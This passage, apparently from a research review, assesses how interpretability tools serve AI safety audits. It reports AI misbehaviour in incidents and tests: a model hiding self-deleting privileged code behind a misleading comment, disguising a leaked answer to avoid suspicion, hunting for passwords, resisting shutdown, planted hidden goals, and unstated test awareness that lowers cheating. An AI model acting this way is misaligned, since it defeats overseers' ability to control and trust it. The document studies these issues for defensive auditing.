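Causal tracing reaches level 1 because researchers including Hase later tested ROME as a way to delete sensitive information, with limited success. Li and colleagues suggested that companies could give ordinary users an unlearned model and keep the original for approved researchers. Companies don't always disclose how they trained a product, so the levels for CUT, RMU and circuit breakers are minimums.

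ROME didn't depend much on causal tracing, since its edits worked at nearly every layer. CUT draws more on research on model internals, because its training target is a steering vector, and Li and colleagues credit representation engineering for the idea. But RMU uses a random direction, which suggests that the general technique of training on activations mattered more than what the direction meant.

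Interpretability deserves limited credit for exposing the failure of unlearning. Deeb and Roger had found the problem by retraining models, and the count of 14 out of 23 comes from output probabilities, which someone could compare without looking at any neurons. In 2024, the one check that used activations had been reassuring. Studying the neurons added an account of how the methods fail, which a developer could use to design a better method or a harder test, though nobody has yet shown that it leads to either.

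## From features and circuits to audits of frontier models

Shone and Dunlap returned to single neurons after most of the field had stopped trying to read them. Researchers had given up because of a problem that Chris Olah and colleagues noticed in 2020. Attempts to solve it became the longest line of exploratory work in interpretability, and Anthropic now uses several of the resulting tools when it audits a model before release.

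### Circuits and superposition

Amodei describes Olah as one of the first people to attempt "a truly systematic research program to open the black box". In 2020, Olah's group examined an image classifier and found a neuron that detected cars. It took input from neurons that detected windows in the upper part of the picture and wheels in the lower part, so a person could read this circuit directly from the weights. But in the next layer, the network spread the car information over several neurons that mostly responded to dogs.

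The group called this superposition. A network doesn't need a separate neuron for each feature, because it can give each one a direction instead, and even a short list of numbers has room for many directions that only partly overlap. Suppose an activation has two numbers and the network needs three features:

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer can multiply the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, add the results, and treat a negative total as zero. If only the first feature is active, the activation is (1, 0), and the layer correctly reads the first feature as 1 and the other two as zero. If the first two are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and each reads as only 0.5. If all three are active, they cancel out. The arrangement works well only if features are rarely active together, which is plausible for a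 language model, since a passage of text mentions very few of the things the model knows about. The arrangement also explains why single neurons are confusing, since the first number in this example changes with all three features.

In 2022, Nelson Elhage, Olah and others at Anthropic trained tiny networks to store more features than the networks had dimensions. The networks used superposition when the features were rarely active, but tended to drop the less important features when all of them were active most of the time.

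In 2020, the researchers compared their work to the first microscopes and wanted to see what close observation would reveal. In their 2022 paper, they also gave a safety reason. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that none of them was for deliberately deceiving people. But the paper's experiments measured how tiny networks arrange features, not progress towards catching a deceptive model.

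### Sparse autoencoders as discovery tools

When Anthropic's team published its framework for circuits in language models in 2021, it had no way to extract features, as Olah recalls in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). Sparse autoencoders were its answer. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation x by adding up feature directions, each multiplied by a strength f that can't be negative:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n·d_n

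Training adjusts the directions, the constant b and the way the network calculates the strengths, to make this loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the activation. The second penalizes every feature it uses, with a weight λ that the researchers choose.

With the three directions above and b at zero, an autoencoder could rebuild the activation (2, 0) by using the first feature at a strength of 2. It could also use strengths of 3, 1 and 1, because equal amounts of all three features cancel. Both reconstructions are perfect, but if λ is 0.1 the first has a loss of 0.2 and the second 0.5, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature. This approach assumes that the network itself works with few features at a time, but the formula doesn't require those features to be meaningful to people.

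In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a single-layer language model. They split the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had published much the same method the month before. In 2024, Anthropic scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet and found features related to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. The researchers warned against reading too much into these features, since a model needs some way to represent deception to understand a novel about a liar.

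### Tracing circuits in a language model

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from one feature to the next. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, describes the circuit tracing method of March 2025 as a way to follow the "step-by-step" computation behind a response to a single prompt. The researchers use features to build and train a stand-in for parts of the model, then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They simplify the resulting graph and test it by suppressing features in the real model.

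In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The graph showed that the model represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it had written any of the second line. This was surprising because the model produces one token at a time. But the researchers said the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graph left out much of what the model did.

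### The auditing game

None of this showed that auditors would learn more with these tools than without them. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first controlled test in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it.

The goal was to get high scores from reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fake University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared. For example, they gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal this. The model also exploited biases held back from this second step, which suggests that it had learned the general goal and not just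 the behaviors it was trained on.

Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and attempts to trick the model into revealing the goal. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the goal.

Every team with the model's weights also had its training data, so the game can't show how much the autoencoders helped. The data also made the search much easier than usual, because it contained invented documents that described the hidden goal. Bricken and others later replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on data without those documents. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for incriminating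 text. A model that developed a bad goal by accident might have no such text in its training data.

The game has still been useful as a test bed. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a similar model and its datasets so that people outside Anthropic could try their own tools on it.

### Turning activations into English

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of the model being studied, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short description z. A second copy, cut off at the layer being studied, is the reconstructor. It reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

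L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA's loss is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The NLAs in their paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This training doesn't reward the verbalizer for writing readable or accurate descriptions, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the reconstruction improved while the descriptions turned into garbled text. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got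 only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

#### The Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the mention of vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. An auditor who saw only the original exchange could easily have concluded that the mention of vodka caused the Russian reply.

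In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and deception appeared in them only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but hadn't planned to mislead anyone. Circuit tracing supported the finding that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, since features for numbers ending in 91 were active while it was still reading the problem.

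#### Results against other tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replayed the auditing game with AI agents, this time training both the NLA and the sparse autoencoder on general text that left out the invented documents. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA found the hidden goal 12–15% of the time without access to the training data, and that agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. They found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

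This answers part of the objection to the original game, but the NLA still had advantages it wouldn't have in a real audit. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer, about as deep as the one used for Opus 4.6, identified individual habits but never the connection between them. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from model internals. The change was reasonable because the old rules had undervalued such evidence, but it favoured the NLA.

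When the agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often typed in "reward model" and found the fake paper almost at once. The NLA didn't help in that setting. Its advantage is therefore greatest when the cause isn't written down anywhere, which may well be true of the most worrying cases.

#### Invented descriptions

An NLA's descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. For the rabbit couplet, one description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

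A statement such as "the model suspects a test" is much harder to check than a quotation, which anyone can compare with the original text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the model was representing dogs, so the paper does not call such claims false.

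*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that training only for reconstruction does not make a description an explanation. A licence plate picks out one car from millions, but you can't learn from it how the engine works. The editing experiments partly answer this criticism. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, rebuilt the activation and steered the model with the difference, the model changed its rhyme about half the time. The descriptions therefore contain something that affects what the model does, though any single sentence in them may still be false.

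Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs could reveal knowledge a model was holding back and detect when a hint had misled it or when it had silently made something up. All the scores improved early in training, but some got worse with more training. Reconstruction is therefore an unreliable guide to how useful an NLA is for auditing. Google DeepMind's team had the same problem when it judged sparse autoencoders by their reconstruction error. Bazzani and Mossing also extended the method to use activations from several layers and tokens and to make fewer false claims, and together these changes improved the scores.

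### What system cards say behaviour did not show

Claude often suspects a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the descriptions for those tokens referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met this criterion, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Measured awareness rose when the researchers steered the model towards it and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic, which is good evidence that the measure tracks something real.

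The measure can also miss awareness. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it detected less awareness than the model had openly stated, apparently because the 50 tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model said so. The researchers didn't compare the measure with asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. The question itself might raise suspicion, and, as they note, a deceptive model could lie. Those are sensible reasons to expect an NLA to do better than asking, but someone still needs to test the two against each other.

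Later system cards contain similar figures. Anthropic reports them for Mythos Preview, which it audited before a limited release in April 2026. Digital Applied (2026) takes the figure for Fable 5 from Anthropic's card, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the latest figure.

| Model | What Anthropic counted | Signs of awareness inside the model | Whether the model mentioned it |
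|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Transcripts from a test of destructive coding | 16% | Never |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Turns in automated audits | 7.6%, including stated awareness | Usually not |
| Claude Fable 5 | Training episodes in coding tasks that invite cheating | About 24% (awareness of grading) | Almost never |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Transcripts from automated audits | 43%, where it seemed to affect a choice | Figure doesn't separate the two |

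These numbers don't form a trend, because their units and scoring rules differ. The last figure rose within its own series, from 32% for Opus 5 to 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. For comparison, Anthropic found signs of awareness in only about 0.3% of Mythos Preview's turns in real internal coding sessions.

The tools also gave conflicting results. On Mythos Preview, a probe for test awareness was noisy and only weakly related to the verbalizer's results. In one transcript, the verbalizer found reasoning about a grader but the sparse autoencoder did not. Anthropic was inclined to believe the verbalizer, because signs of this reasoning appeared at about 10% of the tokens, and suspected that its autoencoder was too small to have learned the right feature. That may be correct, but Anthropic could offer the same explanation if the verbalizer's output were false.

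cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little idea of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. An outsider found part of the answer without looking inside the model. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a coding task that invites cheating, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. As Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so the result is relevant to both. It comes from a couple of days' work on one task, but the drop is large.

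#### Whether the findings changed any decisions

Findings from inside models have led to some changes in training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from later training and checked them for features linked to deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and similar concepts. It flagged a transcript if a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set, used Claude to sort the results, and had people read the worst ones. Anthropic says it sometimes mitigated training problems found this way, but never used the features themselves as a training signal.

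In one flagged transcript, the model had to delete some files but had no tool for it because of a bug. It emptied them instead, while a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. The result was a valid solution, and a check of the finished work might have passed it. Anthropic worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could teach it to ignore other restrictions. The company doesn't say how many problems it fixed, and it didn't compare the features with a language model reading the same transcripts, so it isn't clear how many problems it would have missed without the features.

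Anthropic has explained its release decisions mostly in terms of capabilities and behaviour. It kept Mythos Preview from the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In July, it reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. In August, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It left the estimate at "low" for Opus 5.5 in September.

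### Explaining misbehaviour after the fact

In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly more broadly. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. One of the features that changed most, which they called a "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering towards this feature made a normal model misbehave, and steering away from it made a misaligned model behave better.

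This is a good explanation of something that had puzzled people, and the feature could also serve as an early warning. But the researchers found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to repair a misaligned model, and a developer could use that remedy without knowing about the feature.

Anthropic has investigated several internal incidents involving early versions of Mythos Preview. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it hid code in a configuration file. The code would run with greater privileges and then delete itself. The model gave a plausible reason for the deletion in a comment, writing that it would keep later file comparisons clean. But features for strategic manipulation and concealment were active at the time, and the verbalizer described the deletion as a "cleanup to avoid detection". These two methods work differently, so their agreement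 is stronger evidence than either result alone. In June, Anthropic also concluded from model internals that Mythos 5 knows its reckless actions are wrong while it is taking them.

In other incidents, examining the model's internals added less. One model accidentally saw the answer to its task in a database it had instructions not to read. It submitted the answer with a widened margin of error to avoid suspicion. Features for cheating and avoiding suspicion were active, but anyone could have understood what the model was doing from the transcript, where it had written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

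Such an explanation doesn't always show how to prevent the behaviour. When Mythos Preview was searching a computer's memory for passwords it didn't have, a feature for unsafe code was active. Suppressing the feature stopped the search because the model no longer thought of it. Amplifying the feature also stopped the search, because the model recognised the danger and refused. Anthropic suspects that the feature represents both the action and its wrongness. Steering the model towards calm, positive emotions made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less. A developer who relied on a feature's label to choose which way to steer could easily make the model's behaviour worse.

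### Cases solved without looking inside

Simpler methods have explained some incidents just as well. DeepMind's team explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading the model's written reasoning. Outside investigators used transcripts to study the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Even in the Mythos Preview investigation, Anthropic found it hard to link changes in behaviour during training to particular features, and in some cases it found the cause by searching the training data for key phrases.

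Transcripts record every command an agent ran, so they are usually the best place to learn what happened. Internals are more useful for working out why, but only when the transcript doesn't include the reason or the stated reason might be false. If models write down less of their reasoning in future, as Lindsey expects, such cases will become more common.

Compute also limits how auditors can use NLAs. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so running one on every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Sparse autoencoders and probes need little enough compute to scan far more text. Auditors therefore have a reason to keep using autoencoders to find suspicious passages, even though NLAs did better in the auditing game.

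### Classing the findings

Superposition doesn't get its own row because auditors use it only through sparse autoencoders. The 2020 work on circuits and the 2025 tracing method count as one finding, since the second automates the first. Listing them all separately would count the same audits as successes for exploration more than once.

| Finding | Origin | Delay before use on a real model | Level | Would the audits exist without it? | Advantage over a baseline |
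|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders find features people can name (2023) | Exploratory | About 2 years | 2 | Yes, but with less monitoring of training | None in the auditing game without the invented documents |
| Circuits in image models (2020), later circuit tracing (2025) | Exploratory | About 6 years | 2 | Yes | Not shown |
| Natural language autoencoders (2026) | Goal-directed | Used before publication | 2 | Yes, but in a worse form | Yes, if the auditor lacks the training data |
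| A "toxic persona" feature behind emergent misalignment (2025) | Mixed | No known use yet | 1 | No tool yet | Not shown |

The autoencoder and circuit work had a safety motive, but it is exploratory because the researchers chose experiments to learn how networks represent things and measured how well they could explain them. Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 was the first of the uses traced here and came about two years after the 2023 paper. Rakuten's filter uses autoencoder features in a product, but a fine-tuned text model could do the same job, so the filter doesn't raise the finding to level 3.

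NLAs are harder to classify. Their training score measures reconstruction, and the rabbit couplet tests how a model plans. But the team used models with planted bad goals as an early test set, applied the tool in real audits and measured whether it helped auditors win. Most of the evidence suggests the project was goal-directed, though a reader could reasonably call it mixed. OpenAI's work is mixed because its researchers started from a known safety failure but mostly studied why it happened.

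The long line of exploratory research deserves only part of the credit for NLAs, which don't use sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something like it in 2023, so the idea probably didn't depend on any one team. The older tools were mainly useful for checking results. For example, circuit tracing supported the NLA's account of the rigged calculator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the older tools to choose a layer for the auditing game, and at the later layer the NLA missed the connection that the agents needed to find.

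## Interpretability work that reached no safety use

Project Hindsight studied only successes, and a history of interpretability that covered only probes, steering and audits would have the same flaw. Some of the field's best-known work has no known use by a developer on a real model. Some of this work began with a practical problem and some with curiosity, and it stalled for various reasons.

### Saliency maps

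A doctor might use a saliency map, which marks the pixels that mattered most, to check whether a model that detects pneumonia is responding to the lungs or to a label in the corner of the X-ray. The simplest kind measures how much the score S for a category would change if pixel xᵢ became slightly brighter:

sᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Researchers developed many variants to get cleaner maps, and often chose between them by how convincing the maps looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests that don't depend on looks. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. If a map stays the same in either test, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

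The plain gradient and a method called GradCAM passed the test, because their maps changed when the researchers randomised the network. Guided backpropagation, which ignores negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced maps that hardly changed however much of the network they randomised. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model.

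Some other methods multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, which can mislead people in a less obvious way. Suppose a picture has three pixels with values 0, 0 and 5, and the gradients are 2, −1 and 3. The products are 0, 0 and 15. If random weights change the gradients to −4, 1 and −2, the products become 0, 0 and −10. The sign has flipped, but the third pixel is still the only one that stands out. Someone looking at the map for a handwritten digit on a black background would therefore still see the digit.

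*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) partly defends the methods that failed. It describes tests on pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed by highlighting that object. So the original result depended partly on the choice of pictures, and guided backpropagation's output does sometimes depend on the model.

Stephen Casper and colleagues ran a more practical test in 2023. They planted 12 hidden triggers in an image classifier and tried 16 saliency methods on it. The methods often failed to point to the trigger, even in pictures that contained it.

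Saliency maps count as goal-directed because most were meant to help people check a model's decisions. But their developers seldom measured whether the maps helped, so a strict coder might classify them as mixed. The lack of measurement is probably the main reason so many methods accumulated without a clear winner. Safety researchers then turned to language models, where they usually worry less about which word influenced an answer than about the model's goals.

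### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The US defence agency DARPA tested explanations on users on a large scale. It planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems, and the research ran for four years from 2017 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The intended users included intelligence analysts deciding whether to follow a system's recommendation. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation.

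The programme cost $11.1 million in the 2017 fiscal year, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018). DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26 million for 2020. If DARPA received these amounts in full, the four years cost about $73 million, more than seventy times the largest grant in Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call.

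About 12,700 people took part in the user studies. Turek, the programme's last manager, reports in the presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)* that people preferred systems that explained their decisions. However, explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and were most useful when the AI was wrong. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse.

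Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, were franker about what went wrong in their part of the programme. Many game-playing and control agents scored well but were too brittle for explaining them to be of much use. The human subjects formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how the AI worked and often kept them after seeing explanations.

DARPA also dropped its plan to compare the teams on common problems, because it decided it would learn more from a wider variety. That may have been right, but it made it harder to tell which methods were best. The psychology team was supposed to build a computational model of explanation but produced descriptive models instead. The managers later called the original goal "a bridge too far".

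The programme did have some useful results. One team's tool helped people spot poisoned classifiers, which have a hidden trigger that makes them give wrong answers. In September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the automated systems. Another technique raised accuracy at identifying aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%. The programme also partly funded the work on ROME, the method for editing facts.

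DARPA later funded Assured Autonomy, a programme on the safety of learning systems, which it describes in budget documents as an outgrowth of the explainability programme. But Assured Autonomy's funding began in fiscal 2018, only months after the explainability teams started work, so it can't have relied much on their results.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, its original programme page, DARPA promised a software toolkit that others could adapt for defence or commercial use. The teams produced one, but Turek doesn't name any military system that uses it. The better evidence of failure is that developers of language models built their monitors and audits from other research. The programme's end isn't evidence of failure, because it ended on schedule.

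The most likely reason is that the problem changed. DARPA wanted to help operators who had to rely on classifiers or robots. The programme's managers wrote in 2021 that the "AI apocalypse" had become a "distant curiosity". Within a few years, safety teams wanted specialists to look for hidden behaviour in models, and chatbots could write fluent explanations of anything, true or not. Even when a goal-directed programme chooses a sensible goal and measures progress towards it, the next generation of AI may pose different problems.

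Its user studies still set an example that most researchers haven't followed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans* reports that people who claim to have made AI understandable often don't test that claim on the humans who are supposed to understand it.

### Contrast-consistent search

A probe for truth normally needs examples that people have labelled true or false, and people can't label answers to questions that only a model can answer. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to find what a model represents as true without any labels.

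They turned each question into two texts, x⁺ ending in "yes" and x⁻ ending in "no", and recorded the model's activations on both. They subtracted the average of each group, so that a probe couldn't just detect the word "yes". They then trained a probe p to make this loss small across all the questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second penalises a probe for giving both answers a probability near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

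Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt pushed the model towards wrong answers, which a safety team would want.

A probe can satisfy the formula without detecting truth. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, added "banana" to the end of half the questions and "shed" to the other half. A probe can get a very low loss by marking "yes" as true for every banana question and "no" as true for every shed question, because the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" still add up to 1. The method often found the difference between banana and shed questions instead of the right answers. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the method could find Alice's opinion instead. Farquhar and colleagues also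 proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula equally well.

The method finds whichever consistent property is most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes truth. Checking whether it is truth requires labels, and a user who has labels can train an ordinary probe instead. The idea was goal-directed and reached level 1, an experiment on a safety problem. Other researchers took about a year to show why it couldn't be trusted beyond that level.

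### The indirect-object circuit

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues published the circuit that Leo Gao uses as a benchmark for ambitious interpretability. It consists of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that use a simple procedure to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer later heads away from "John", and the last group copies the remaining name.

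To test the explanation, they replaced the output of everything outside the circuit with its average value. The model kept 87% of its original preference for "Mary" over "John". But when they disabled the main copying heads, backup heads took over the copying. This was an early example of the self-repair that makes Rohin Shah doubtful about interpreting such results.

Other researchers found circuits for comparing years and for adding numbers in a tiny network. Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question. They found the relevant heads, but their explanation of what those heads did was only partly right when they changed the answer labels. In 2024, Joseph Miller and colleagues found that scores like Wang's 87% can change a lot with seemingly minor choices about how to disable the rest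 of the model.

These circuits stayed at level 0 partly because researchers chose behaviours simple enough to explain completely, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and nobody needs to monitor a model for those. Each explanation also took a lot of skilled labour and didn't transfer to the next behaviour. The methods have been more useful than the findings. Researchers now use the indirect-object circuit to check new tools, because they know roughly what the answer should be, and circuit tracing automates some of the work that Wang's team did by hand.

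### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Feature visualisation is an older exploratory method that produced many of the field's most famous images. A researcher starts with an image of random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect a chosen neuron's activation, and repeatedly adjusts the image to increase it. The result might be a swirl of dog snouts or wheels.

Judy Borowski and colleagues tested whether these synthetic pictures help people predict what activates part of a network. They showed volunteers images that activated the part strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Volunteers who saw synthetic pictures were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the examples were ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, volunteers were right 92% of the time.

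In 2023, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone could also fake the pictures by modifying a network so that visualising a neuron produced an image unrelated to what the neuron did on real photographs. This works because the synthetic images look so unlike photographs that a network can process them differently. The researchers found signs of such a difference in unmodified networks too.

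Feature visualization stalled because a simpler method worked better and because safety research moved from images to text. Words can't be adjusted in small steps as pixels can, and word sequences that strongly activate a neuron are often gibberish. Researchers still usually name a neuron or feature by looking up the real examples that activate it most, which was the baseline in Borowski's study.

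### Sparse autoencoders as classifiers

Sparse autoencoders are useful in audits, but many researchers hoped they would also make better detectors. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar inputs than an ordinary probe, which might pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

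In March 2025, the team published results from training detectors for harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of text absent from their training data. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar text, where the team had expected it to do better. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap.

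Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison that year on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They chose conditions that should favour readable features: very few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on held-out examples, first from a set of ordinary classifiers and then from the same set with autoencoder probes added. The autoencoder probes did best on some datasets, but adding them to the set did not consistently improve results.

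They also looked at uses such as spotting mislabelled data and accidental patterns. The features helped at first, but simpler methods then achieved similar results. This comparison was not fully independent of DeepMind's, since Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. Still, it covered enough datasets that one badly chosen task is unlikely to explain the results.

The evidence is against using autoencoders as classifiers by default, but there may be exceptions, which a developer would have to test. The main counterexample is Rakuten's filter for personal data, though its advantage over raw activations disappeared on English-only data.

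Nanda's team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Its examples include features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing in its input. If researchers already know what they want to detect, the team recommends building a dataset for it.

### Whether superposition was the wrong problem

Researchers built sparse autoencoders to undo superposition, so we would judge that work differently if networks hardly use superposition. Nick Cammarata, who helped produce the original evidence for it, now argues that they hardly do. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit in which information about cars seemed to spread over neurons for dogs. Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit, because nothing later in the network recovers the car information from that combination of neurons. Cammarata knows of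 no other published circuit that could serve as evidence of superposition.

Cammarata proposes instead that neurons grow related offshoots, as a tree branch does. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it combined unrelated things. Cammarata also retrained the old image classifier, with an improved design, at sizes covering a 300-fold range. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated concepts. For example, they responded to cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car.

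Cammarata made a preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90% of these sides have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models probably explain some of the difference, but so does the definition of "one job". Cammarata says the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts.

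There is still a good case for the older view. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but represents each one with 768 numbers, so the tokens' directions can't all be at right angles. Tiny networks trained by Anthropic also learned to store more features than they had dimensions when those features were rarely active. Cammarata's evidence is mostly about neurons, but probes and autoencoders often work on the lists of numbers passed between layers, which may have no natural unit to interpret.

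*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on LessWrong, gives three ways for a neuron to respond to several things without superposition. For instance, the network's features may be at right angles to each other but not line up with single neurons. A neuron that responds to several things is therefore not proof of superposition. By the same reasoning, finding neurons that each respond to one thing doesn't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model.

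Cammarata went back to a famous circuit out of curiosity and made the evidence from image models look weak. The question is still open for language models. If Cammarata is right, many researchers spent years working from a wrong premise, and another careful look at that circuit might have corrected them sooner. DeepMind's practical tests led the team to give autoencoders a lower priority in 2025, but those tests couldn't have shown that the premise was wrong.

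### Findings that served capability or science

Some interpretability research was useful to people who weren't working on safety. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists several cases in which such research led to better models. Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher, is answering critics who say that interpretability never improves anything, so it is worth checking how much the findings contributed to those models.

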